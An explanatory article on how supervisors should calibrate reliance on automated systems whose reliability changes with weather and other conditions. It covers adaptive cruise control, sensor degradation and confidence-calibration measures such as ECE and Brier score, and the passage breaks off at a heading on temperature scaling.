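# Supervising imperfect automation when its reliability changes with the conditions

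## What supervising imperfect automation involves

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, watches its work and steps in when it goes wrong. The person may be a driver, a pilot, a railway signaller or someone at a desk directing uninhabited vehicles in the air, on land or on water. The handbook chapter *Telerobotics* (2016) places supervisory control at one end of a range of ways to run a robot and direct control, in which the user steers every motion without automated help, at the other. Most automation works better in some conditions than in others, so the supervisor has to judge how far to depend on it in the current conditions, such as the weather and the road.

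Adaptive cruise control is an everyday example. The driver chooses a speed and a following distance. A radar or camera measures the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the system slows the car when the gap closes and speeds it up when the road clears. The system does this by default, so the driver no longer works the pedals. The driver still has to watch the road and intervene in time, because heavy rain can weaken the sensor's view of the car in front and leave the braking to the driver.

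With a decision aid, nothing happens until the person chooses. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a task modelled on defence work, in which an operator sends one of two uninhabited vehicles to search an area. Software called the Recommender compares the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily third parties could discover them. It weights the three according to the mission, adjusts for factors along each route, such as rain, and recommends one vehicle as Plan A. The operator accepts Plan A or picks the other vehicle, Plan B.

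Suppose a mission puts 80% of the weight on speed. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 25, but rain on the first route adds another 10, so vehicle 2 is the right choice. If the Recommender leaves the rain out of its sum, it will put vehicle 1 forward, and only an operator who notices the rain symbol on the map has grounds to refuse. (The minutes are invented. The error is one that the task's designers built in.)

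Real installations often mix the two arrangements. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes software on parts of the British railway that sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. Signallers monitor the software and can switch it off over one stretch of track, or set a route by hand before it does. They do both far more often than they shut it down altogether.

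### Why the person stays

Engineers can sometimes perfect a machine so that it needs no supervisor. Feary and Roth (2014) give driverless trains as an example in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*. They attribute the success to the designers' ability to describe, control and anticipate the environment. Designers cannot do this in the same way for a public road in November.

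Making each part dependable is also not enough. Feary and Roth cite Boeing's count of 75 fatal accidents in the worldwide commercial jet fleet between 2003 and 2012. In most of them, no major component failed and the aircraft's systems worked as designed. Even when a part does fail, the harm can come from how the rest of the system uses its output. In February 2009, a Boeing 737 approached Amsterdam with a faulty radar altimeter on the captain's side. The crew knew about the fault but did not realise that the false readings also fed the autothrottle. The autothrottle supplied too little thrust, and the aircraft stalled. It showed the crew the same indication for two different behaviours, and they would have expected to see one of them at that point.

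The case supports arguments both for and against human supervision, since the supervisors were present and did not save the aircraft. But people also recover from situations that no designer foresaw. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, after the earthquake and tsunami had cut all power, operators ran sensors from car batteries to check the reactors' condition.

As a machine improves, its supervisor gets less practice at the task and spends longer watching it work without error. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) report in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that some theorists consider it sensible to check an aid less when its record is good. However, its rare errors are then the most likely to be missed.

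### Reliability, hits, misses and false alarms

Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation is right or does what it should. Balfe and colleagues say a system may be reliable because it does not break down or because it keeps making correct decisions, and they call the second sense competence. Competence is the sense that matters for supervision, because a radar with no fault can still lose the car ahead in heavy rain.

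Someone also has to decide what counts as correct. An aid can get a fact wrong and still recommend the better vehicle. Gegoff and colleagues counted such cases as unreliable, whereas Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, using a similar task, counted them as reliable. Two aids with the same reliability percentage may therefore differ in quality.

When a machine's job is to detect something, it can be wrong in two ways. A hit is a detection of something that is really there. A miss is a failure to detect it, and a false alarm is a detection of something that is not there. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, set up an aid of this kind for pharmacists who check whether a bottle holds the right pills. They fixed its performance over 100 bottles in advance:

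| | Aid advises "reject" | Aid advises "accept" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills (24 bottles) | 22 hits | 2 misses |
| Right pills (76 bottles) | 16 false alarms | 60 rightly passed |

The aid is right in 82 cases out of 100. Its advice to accept is right in 60 cases out of 62 (about 97%), but its advice to reject is right in only 22 out of 38 (about 58%). A pharmacist who knows only the overall 82% will underrate the advice to accept and overrate the advice to reject.

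Designers often choose this imbalance because a missed error may send a patient home with the wrong drug, while a false alarm only requires a second look. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the same fail-safe approach in alarm systems generally. Designers set the threshold low to miss few problems, and most of the alarms then turn out to be false.

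This problem is worse when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, note that because collisions are so uncommon, only a small proportion of a car's collision warnings mark a real near-collision. If a driver meets one emergency in 10,000 minutes of driving, a system that warns of it and also gives one false warning in each of just ten other minutes will be wrong in ten of its eleven warnings.

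### Reliance, misuse and disuse

Reliance means acting on the automation's output or leaving it in control. Some researchers use the word more narrowly to mean the tendency to take an alarm's silence as proof that all is well, a sense recorded in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*.

A supervisor can accept right advice (correct acceptance), reject wrong advice (correct rejection), accept wrong advice (misuse) or reject right advice (disuse). Several papers call correct acceptance a "hit", which is easy to confuse with the machine's own detections. When Parasuraman and Riley set out the terms misuse and disuse in 1997, they defined them more broadly. Misuse was overreliance of any kind, including poor monitoring, and disuse was neglect of the automation. They also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard to its effect on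 the people left in charge.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Some paper mills lost part of the benefit of automated controllers because operators rejected them.

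Both errors can be written as rates. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* does so for a system that marks possible threats in undersea images:

- misuse rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice seen
- disuse rate = 1 − (right advice accepted ÷ all right advice seen)

If an aid is right 90 times in 100, an operator who accepts all its advice will also be right 90 times, with a disuse rate of zero and a misuse rate of 100%. If the operator starts refusing advice at random, misuse falls and disuse rises by the same amount. This changes only the operator's response bias, the inclination to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. Lowering one rate without raising the other requires better sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

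### An average that is true in neither condition

Consider an invented system that runs in clear weather five-sixths of the time and in fog the remaining sixth. In clear weather it is right in 98% of cases. In fog it is right in 50%, which for a choice between two options is no better than tossing a coin. Its average reliability is

(5/6 × 98%) + (1/6 × 50%) = 90%.

The overall error rate of one in ten is correct, but it doesn't describe how the system performs in either clear weather or fog. Over 600 cases, the system makes 10 errors in the 500 cases with clear weather and 50 in the 100 cases with fog. Fog therefore accounts for a sixth of the cases but five-sixths of the errors. A supervisor who expects one error in ten will check too much on clear days and far too little in fog.

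The average also depends on the weather as much as on the machine. The same system, with unchanged software, would average 82% on a coast where there is fog a third of the time, and 98% if tested only on dry summer days. The supervisor needs to know the conditional reliability, which is the share of right answers within one set of conditions.

### Trust calibration and confidence calibration

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an aid but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

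Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in the automation and what the automation can do in the case at hand. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is called overtrust and can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is called distrust and can lead to disuse. Lee and See add two measures. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time, including those caused by a new situation.

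The fog example requires both temporal specificity and resolution. A driver who gives the system 90% trust in all weather matches its average capability exactly, but trusts it slightly too little in clear weather and far too much in fog. This driver's trust has no temporal specificity. Another driver's trust falls from 95% in clear weather to 85% in fog. The change is in the right direction, but trust drops only 10 points when capability drops 48, which is poor resolution.

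Confidence calibration concerns the machine's own figures. Some systems attach a probability to each output, such as "pedestrian, 80%". The system is calibrated if, across all the cases where it gives 80%, it turns out to be right in 80% of them, and likewise for every other value. (The formula for measuring the mismatch belongs with the account of how systems estimate their uncertainty.)

Trust calibration and confidence calibration are easy to confuse, since both compare a level of belief with a level of performance. In trust calibration the belief is a person's. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, describe it as human expertise in predicting the automation's errors. They distinguish this from the automation's confidence, which is its own prediction of its accuracy in each case. Either can be good while the other is poor. If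 the invented system reports 98% confidence in clear weather and 50% in fog, its confidence is calibrated, but a driver who never looks at the number may go on overtrusting the system. If it reports 98% in all weathers, its confidence is badly off in fog, but an experienced driver may still trust it as much as its accuracy warrants.

A system's confidence can also be calibrated on average but of little use. If the system reported 90% confidence in all 600 cases, it would be right in 90% of them and pass the test, but its confidence would not help the driver tell a clear day from a foggy one.

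### From conditions to action

The outcome depends on six things in sequence: the conditions (such as the weather), the automation's reliability in them, its estimate of its own uncertainty, the display, the supervisor's judgement and the action. A failure at any of them can lead to a bad outcome even if the others are sound.

The fog degrades what the sensor receives, and reliability drops from 98% to 50%. This is a condition-based failure, unlike an event-based one, such as when a car ahead brakes harder than the automation can. The system's estimate of its own uncertainty may not reflect the drop. Even if it does, the display still has to show it, and many displays include no information about uncertainty. The British route-setting software doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to decide when to intervene.

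The supervisor then forms a judgement, and the display is only one source of information. A driver can see fog through the windscreen, but an operator choosing between two distant vehicles has only the screen and so depends more on whoever designed it. Whether to rely on the automation, check it or take over also depends on how serious an error would be and how much time is left. Gegoff and colleagues gave their operators up to 60 seconds to accept or reject a plan, whereas a driver closing on a stopped car has a few seconds at most, and even a perfectly accurate warning is of little use if reading it takes up that time.

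The action also affects later judgements. Lee and See model trust as changing with each round of reliance and its results. If a driver leaves the system on in drizzle and it works, they will expect it to work next time, perhaps in heavier rain than it can handle. A driver who switches it off at the first drops doesn't find out how well it would have worked.

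## How weather and obstruction change reliability

Most driver-assistance systems and mobile robots depend on some mix of cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records light from the scene. A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times the echoes to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A radar also times echoes, but it uses radio waves, whose wavelength is thousands of times longer than that of the lidar's light. Weather that disables one of these sensors may therefore leave another almost unaffected.

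### Rain, fog and snow in the air

Droplets weaken a lidar pulse on its way out and again on its way back. In uniform fog, the share of the light that survives the round trip to an object R metres away is

e^(−2αR),

where α measures how much light the fog removes per metre. With an invented α of 0.02, 37% of the light survives at 25 metres, 14% at 50 metres and only 2% at 100 metres. Distant objects return fewer points and then none, so the detector misses them. Droplets also reflect some light straight back to the sensor. This puts points in the cloud where there is only water, and can cause a false alarm. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists both effects among the ways in which bad weather degrades detection.

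*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) adds rain and fog to simulated driving data. The rain removes more lidar points at longer range and creates false returns close to the car, while the fog shortens the lidar's range and makes its distance measurements noisier. The radar data are unchanged, because earlier studies found that rain and fog had negligible effects on radar and no validated model existed for simulating a loss. This choice is reasonable, but it means that the radar in any system tested on these data will appear unaffected by rain.

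In its manual for the Leon, SEAT tells drivers to switch off adaptive cruise control in "heavy rain, snow or spray" because the system may detect the vehicle in front poorly or not at all. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2022) reports that, in tests on whole cars, some cars reacted to falling rain as if it were an object and braked, sometimes very harshly. Others lost track of the vehicle ahead and sped up. The cars usually corrected themselves soon afterwards. They combined radar with cameras, so the results don't show that the radar was at fault.

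Adaptive cruise control speeds up when the road clears, and also when it loses track of the vehicle ahead. The driver feels the braking from a false alarm at once, but a miss may cause only a gentle acceleration towards a car that the driver assumes the system is following.

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that lidar detection became more accurate as snow got heavier in two sets of winter driving data. The falling flakes added noise, but the target vehicles also returned many more points, which outweighed the noise. Yang and Bos suggest, but have not yet tested, that settled snow enlarges a vehicle's surface and scatters the laser light in all directions, whereas bare paint would reflect much of it away like a mirror.

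### Fog, dust and glare on cameras

Fog and airborne dust scatter light between an object and the camera. Contrast falls with distance until the object merges into the background, and the system's usual error is to miss the object. Fog limits a vision system in the same way as it limits a person, according to a report quoted by the trade magazine ITS International. The driver then has trouble checking the camera by looking through the windscreen, because both lose the view together. Poor visibility is also the subject of a federal investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system.

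Bad weather can block a camera's view completely. K-Radar is a public collection of 58 driving sequences recorded with camera, lidar and radar in various kinds of weather. *RAF* (2026) sorts them by the state of the camera image. The image is clear in 21 sequences, partly blocked by snow, rain or fog in 28, and fully blocked in nine, where no object is visible. Better software for interpreting camera images could not detect a car in those nine.

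When the sun is low, light shining into the lens can saturate part of the image and hide a traffic sign or pedestrian there. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) simulated stop-sign detection with the sun directly ahead and found that small changes in the sun's height could have a large effect. The simulation also altered the sign's appearance, so the failures can't be attributed to the sun alone.

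Glare can also create obstacles. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) measured its effect on the map that a robot uses to tell free ground from blocked ground. The figures below are for an ordinary method of combining depth readings:

| | No glare | Moderate glare | Severe glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-obstacle rate | 0.009 | 0.168 | 0.432 |
| Emergency stops per 10 metres | 0.12 | 2.35 | 6.84 |
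| Successful runs | 100% | 81.5% | 28.6% |

The robot stopped and made detours for things that were not there. A method that gave less weight to unreliable readings kept the success rate at 91.4% in severe glare. How much glare reduced the success rate therefore depended on the software too, so a supervisor who had learned how one robot behaves in glare could be badly wrong about another.

Flashing lights can make an object detector find a vehicle in some frames and miss it in others. Detectors usually report only the objects whose confidence score is above a threshold, and the score can rise and fall across that threshold as the lights flash. *PaniCar* (2025) gives an example from the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, in which one detector's score for a vehicle was 0.98 with the vehicle's emergency lights off and 0.03 with them on. The effect was mainly a problem in the dark. Tracking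 software needs to match an object from one frame to the next to estimate its speed and direction. If the detector misses the vehicle in too many frames, the software loses the track, even though the detector found the vehicle several times.

### Dirt, ice and hidden objects

Snow that causes no trouble while falling can disable a sensor once it builds up there. In the Department of Transportation's tests, no car had difficulty in light falling snow, but every car with ice on its sensors failed to work properly, because the ice blocked both radar and cameras. Slushy snow on the radar was also a concern. A blockage can outlast the weather that caused it, so a driver who sets off under a clear sky after a night of sleet may see no reason to doubt the system.

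Dirt has much the same effect, on radar as well as cameras. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in outward-facing sensors, draws on research into sediment on radar covers. It also includes work on misaligned radar, overheating and interference between lidars, none of which a driver could predict from the weather.

A parked van can hide a pedestrian from a sensor that is clean and working perfectly. The sensor measures the side of the van correctly but receives nothing from the space behind it, and the software makes a mistake if it treats that space as empty. If the pedestrian was visible before walking behind the van, the software must either stop tracking the person or keep predicting where they are, and either choice can be wrong. The driver has nearly the same blind spot but may slow down because of it.

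An object can be outside a sensor's coverage even when nothing blocks the view. SEAT's manual illustrates this with a motorcyclist ahead who is outside the radar's range of detection. Sharing sensor data between vehicles, which *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* studies, can fill some of these gaps if another vehicle with a better view is nearby.

### Event-based and condition-based failures

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, distinguish event-based from condition-based failures of adaptive cruise control. Their event is hard braking by the car ahead, and their condition is rain.

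The simulated system could brake at no more than 0.28 g, a little over a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose two cars are travelling at 55 mph, 1.5 seconds apart, and the leading car brakes to a stop at 0.6 g (an invented figure). The leading car stops in about 51 metres. The gap adds another 37, so the following car has 88 metres to stop, but at 0.28 g it needs 110. Whenever these figures recur, it will hit the leading car unless the driver brakes harder. A driver who knows the limit can see the cause of the failure and be certain of the result.

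Seppelt and Lee call rain a probabilistic cue because heavier and longer rain makes a sensor failure more likely without showing that one is happening. The behaviour of the car ahead doesn't confirm a failure either, because the two are unrelated. The car may be driving at a steady speed when the radar loses it. The gap to the car ahead shrinks in both types of failure, but in the rain this may be the first definite sign that anything is wrong.

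How much the automation still helps also depends on the conditions. In an earlier simulator study with 16 drivers, *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, Seppelt, Lees and Lee made rain and fog build up over 90 seconds and then ease off. The heavier the rain, the more often the radar failed and the longer each failure lasted. In separate periods of heavy traffic, the car ahead braked harder than the system could match. The system still braked as hard as it could in traffic, and there were no collisions while it was engaged, compared with eight under manual control. When the sensor failed in rain, the system could not detect the car ahead and so did not brake for it. There was one collision in rain with the system engaged and three under manual control, too few to show a difference. The researchers concluded that the safety benefit they had found in traffic was absent in rain.

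The simulation made rain more damaging to radar than recent perception studies suggest. This limits how far its results apply to a particular modern car, but the distinction applies to any sensor that a condition can degrade, such as a camera in low sun, which fails in the same uncertain way.

### Reliability within one condition

In symbols, conditional reliability is P(correct | condition). The average, like the 90% in the earlier fog example, is a weighted sum of such values:

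P(correct) = Σ P(correct | condition) × P(condition).

For each condition, the supervisor of a detector needs two reliability figures, one for an alarm and one for silence, as with the pharmacists' aid.

Take an invented obstacle detector. An obstacle is present in 1% of cases, whatever the weather. In clear weather the detector responds to 95% of obstacles and gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases without one. In fog the rates are 70% and 15%. Over 10,000 cases in each condition, the results are:

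| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 95 | 70 |
| Misses | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,485 |
| Correct silences | 9,405 | 8,415 |
| Right overall | 95% | about 85% |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 16% | 4.5% |
| Chance that silence hides an obstacle | 1 in 1,882 | about 1 in 282 |

The chance that an alarm is right comes from Bayes' rule. If p is the share of cases with an obstacle, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

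P(obstacle | alarm) = hp ÷ [hp + f(1 − p)].

In clear weather this is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%. As with collision warnings, the figure is low because the hazard is rare. In fog it falls to 4.5%.

Overall reliability drops by only ten percentage points, but an obstacle is now about seven times as likely to be present when the detector is silent, and an alarm is less than a third as likely to be right. The supervisor therefore has reason to depend less on both silence and alarms. Fog has increased both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so the detector has lost some of its ability to tell an obstacle from empty road. Resetting its threshold would not restore its clear-weather performance, because that would lower one rate only by raising the other.

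Weather may also change how often obstacles occur. If fog causes more cars to stop on the road and the share of cases with an obstacle rises to 3%, an alarm is right 12.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as before. But an obstacle is now present in about one in 93 cases where the detector gives no alarm. These rates change even though the detector itself is no better or worse, which is one reason a driver can't tell from a hit rate measured on a test track how likely an alarm on the road is to be right.

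### The edges of the operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Some of its limits are easy to state. For example, the cruise control that Seppelt and colleagues simulated operated between 20 and 85 mph, a range that a driver can check with a speedometer.

Limits for weather are rarely so clear. SEAT's warning about heavy rain gives no rate of rainfall, and few drivers could measure one anyway. A figure in millimetres per hour would also leave out the spray from a lorry and the dirt already on the sensor. *RAF* similarly notes that the labels on K-Radar's original test groups, such as fog, rain and heavy snow, do not show how much of the camera image is missing. Yang and Bos warn that broad categories of weather severity can mislead anyone judging a detector, because other things change along with the weather.

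Combinations of conditions also affect reliability. A system might cope with thin fog at noon and with low sun on a clear evening, but fail when thin fog and low sun occur together. Testers would have to cover combinations as well as separate conditions, and there are far too many combinations to test them all.

Reliability usually falls gradually as fog thickens. Even with a perfect measure of fog, someone would have to decide when the conditional reliability is too low for the task, and that point is the edge of the domain. A slow delivery robot could reasonably have a wider domain than a car on a motorway, even with the same sensor.

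Designers could define the limit by the state of the sensor instead of the weather, for example by the distance at which a lidar still returns enough points from a car. Software can check this limit more directly than "heavy rain". But drivers can see rain and not how many points the lidar is returning, so they would depend on the system to tell them when it is about to cross the limit.

### The debate over "automation failure"

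A radar can lose track of a car in the rain even when it is working as designed. International safety standards for cars treat this kind of hazard separately from malfunctions. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but meets conditions it cannot handle.

Researchers who study how people work with automation have had a similar argument. Skraaning and Jamieson objected to definitions of automation failure that are too narrow, such as the sudden loss of a function, or too broad. They proposed a taxonomy with three main categories. Elementary failures occur when a part or program breaks down. Systemic failures arise from interactions between components and logic, or from using automation outside the conditions it was designed for. In a human–automation interaction breakdown, the design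 leaves the operator unable to understand what the automation is doing, for instance because it has changed mode without clearly showing it.

Kanaan and Donmez proposed adding weather-related sensor failures to the systemic category. The category suits the cruise control that loses its target in the rain and speeds up, since every part works as designed but the car still does the wrong thing. In their review of driving automation research, 82 of the 93 studies they could place in the taxonomy involved unexpected or hidden modes, and only two used a systemic failure. If weather-related failures belong in that category, researchers have done very little to test how drivers handle them.

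Other researchers question where the boundaries of automation failure should lie. Van Paassen and colleagues (2024) argue that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them, so they will see any loss of support as a failure, whatever its cause. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants to place failures within a wider system of several people and machines, which could include the person who should have cleaned the sensor or closed the road. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses the limits of the concept as its boundaries widen. She doubts that a taxonomy will directly improve anyone's understanding of how to prevent failures, but thinks it could help testers identify hazards.

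*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes what the interface shows the crew, including when the automation "performs as designed" and the result is still unsafe. This is closer to the supervisor's problem, because a driver whose radar has lost the car ahead must brake whether the cause is rain or a blown fuse. The cause matters more beforehand, when the driver has some reason to expect trouble in rain but no warning that a fuse will blow.

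## How a system estimates its own uncertainty

Many systems estimate how likely each output is to be right and report that estimate as a confidence figure. Engineers can produce this figure in several ways, each of which goes wrong in different circumstances.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Many perception systems use a classifier, a neural network that assigns each object to one of a fixed set of classes. For each class it produces a number called a logit. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

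probability of class k = e^(z_k) ÷ Σ e^(z_j),

where z_k is the logit for class k and the sum covers all the classes. With logits of 4 for "car", 2 for "bus" and 0 for "truck", the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The classifier's answer is "car", and its confidence is about 87%.

The formula doesn't ensure that such answers are right 87% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the large networks of the time tended to be overconfident, whereas a small, older design was about as confident as it was accurate. The paper attributes the overconfidence to training, which adjusts a network to reduce a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Once the network gets nearly all its training examples right, training can still reduce the penalty by pushing the probabilities of those answers closer to 100%. That extra confidence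 is often unjustified on new images.

Another approach is to compare several models. Engineers might train five networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their probabilities. If three give "pedestrian" 90% and two give it 20%, the average is 62%, so disagreement lowers the confidence. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, runs one network several times with different parts switched off at random. Neither method helps with an error that all the models share, such as one they learned from the same clear-weather images.

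A sensor-quality measure, such as the share of a camera image that is blocked or saturated, uses only the input, so it can detect a problem before the classifier produces an answer. But "30% of the image blocked" is not a probability that the answer is right. Converting one to the other requires testing the system on partly blocked images.

A system can estimate its uncertainty from a table of its past test results under different conditions, such as weather. It looks up the current weather and shows how often it was right in that weather, perhaps 98% of the time in clear weather and 50% in fog. Every case in the same weather gets the same figure, so the table can't distinguish an easy foggy case from a hard one.

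Sometimes engineers know enough about the likely errors to calculate the uncertainty directly. *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2015) does this for a robot arm that puts a peg into a hole while a person helps steer it. The robot has only a planned position for the hole, and the true position varies around it in a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, σ. The probability of failure rises as the peg gets closer, and the machine's share of control is 1 minus that probability. Its share is about 98% at 2σ from the planned position, 84% at 1σ, and 50% at the planned position itself. The person, who can see the real hole through a camera, therefore does more of the steering where the robot's plan is most likely to be wrong.

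The calculation is only as accurate as the assumed spread. If the holes vary twice as much as the engineers believe, the 98% should be 84%. Owan and colleagues' rule for several independent kinds of failure is also doubtful. It multiplies the failure probabilities and subtracts the product from 1. For two kinds of failure with a probability of 10% each, this gives 99%, which is the chance that they won't both happen. If either would spoil the task, the confidence should be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

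### Noisy input and unfamiliar input

Fog can make a system uncertain in two ways. It can remove the detail that distinguishes a pedestrian from a post, and training cannot restore that detail. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Fog can also produce images unlike any in the training data, so the network has not learned what a car looks like in them. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more training images of fog would reduce it.

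A system with noisy input needs another sensor, such as radar, or a closer look. If the input is unfamiliar, its developers need more data, which won't come in time to help a driver already in fog.

A classifier's score can reflect noise reasonably well if the training data contained similar noise, because the network has learned that a blurred shape may belong to more than one class. The score is much less reliable for unfamiliar input. The softmax divides 100% among the classes the network was trained on, so a classifier trained only on cars, buses and trucks assigns the full 100% to those three even when the image shows a tram.

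In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on handwritten digits and then gave them images from a collection that contained no digits, so every answer was wrong. With most of the methods they compared, the networks were still highly confident in their answers.

### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

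A real test never has enough cases to check every possible value of p, so researchers group cases with similar confidence into bins. For each bin B_m, containing |B_m| cases, they calculate

- acc(B_m) = number of right answers in the bin ÷ |B_m|
- conf(B_m) = sum of the confidence figures in the bin ÷ |B_m|

A reliability diagram groups a system's answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the system is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, for example when answers given with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a large gap may come from only a few.

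Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps and gives each bin a weight equal to its share of the N cases:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| ÷ N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

The ECE depends on how wide the bins are. The invented system from earlier is right in 98% of clear-weather cases and 50% of foggy ones, with five clear cases for each foggy one. Suppose it reports 93% confidence in clear weather and 83% in fog. If one bin runs from 80% to 100%, it holds all the cases, and the average confidence of 91.3% is close to the average accuracy of 90%, so the ECE is only 1.3 points. Splitting that bin at 90% separates the clear cases from the foggy ones and raises the ECE to 9.7 points.

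The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and what happened:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)²,

where p_i is the confidence in case i, and o_i is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. (For more than two classes, Ovadia and colleagues average the squared error over all the classes, which gives the same result when there are only two.) A system gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the true probability in each case. ECE has no such property. As Ovadia and colleagues point out, a model can achieve perfect calibration by giving the same overall average every time.

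### A figure that is right on average

Over 600 cases, the invented system is right in 490 of the 500 with clear weather and 50 of the 100 with fog, or 540 in all. Three displays could report its confidence as follows:

| Figure shown | Error in clear weather | Error in fog | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 8 points too low | 40 points too high | 0 | 0.090 |
| Always 98% | None | 48 points too high | 8 points | 0.096 |
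| 98% in clear weather, 50% in fog | None | None | 0 | 0.058 |

The display that always shows 90% has an ECE of zero because its errors cancel out: 500 cases at 8 points too low balance 100 cases at 40 points too high. Its Brier score is

(0.9 × 0.1²) + (0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09.

For the display that shows 98% and 50%, the score is 0.0196 in clear weather and 0.25 in fog. The weighted average is

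(5/6 × 0.0196) + (1/6 × 0.25) = 0.058.

Ovadia and colleagues give a breakdown of the Brier score that accounts for the difference. The score equals uncertainty, minus resolution, plus a penalty for poor calibration. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, and here it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for every display. Neither of the two calibrated displays pays a penalty. Resolution measures how well the figures separate cases in which the system does better than average from those in which it does worse. It is zero for any display that never changes. For the display that shows 98% and 50%, it is

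(5/6 × 0.08²) + (1/6 × 0.40²) = 0.032,

and 0.09 − 0.032 = 0.058.

A useful confidence figure therefore has to be calibrated within each condition and change when conditions change the system's reliability. A single expected calibration error (ECE) for all weather can't establish either. Even a figure that meets both requirements may not lead people to rely on the system appropriately, because the trust people report can differ from how they act, as Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) note in their survey, *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*.

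### Calibration in fog, rain and snow

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on clear daytime driving scenes only. They then tested them, without further training, on ACDC, a collection of real driving images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The table gives the ECE of three of the detectors, in percentage points:

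| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8m | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 |

Bad weather doesn't always make a detector's confidence figures less reliable. In the study, it worsened calibration for Faster R-CNN and DETR, which were already poorly calibrated, but all three YOLO models were slightly better calibrated in bad weather than in clear weather.

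Expected calibration error (ECE) covers only the objects a detector reports, because the detector gives no confidence score for a pedestrian it misses. YOLOv8m found 54% of the pedestrians in the clear daytime images but only 32% of those in the night images, even though its ECE was lower at night, which indicates better calibration. A driver could therefore see reliable confidence scores on the screen and still not know that the detector had missed about two-thirds of the pedestrians.

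The remaining studies here, apart from one on object detection, concern semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich (2025), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy*, tested networks on Cityscapes, a widely used set of urban street images, with artificial fog and rain added. Calibration got worse as the fog thickened but stayed fairly stable in rain. *Semantic Prism* (2026) reports an ECE of between 8 and 12 points for several networks trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC images of real bad weather. Even the best-calibrated network assigned a low risk to some of its errors.

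A system can also become underconfident when conditions change. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) trained a model to estimate the probability that each box from a detector contains a real object. On new images from the driving collection used to train it, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.11 points. In fog images from another collection, boxes it gave about a 9% probability contained real objects 17% of the time. A supervisor who had learned to discount the system's confidence in fog would have made this error worse.

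### Temperature scaling

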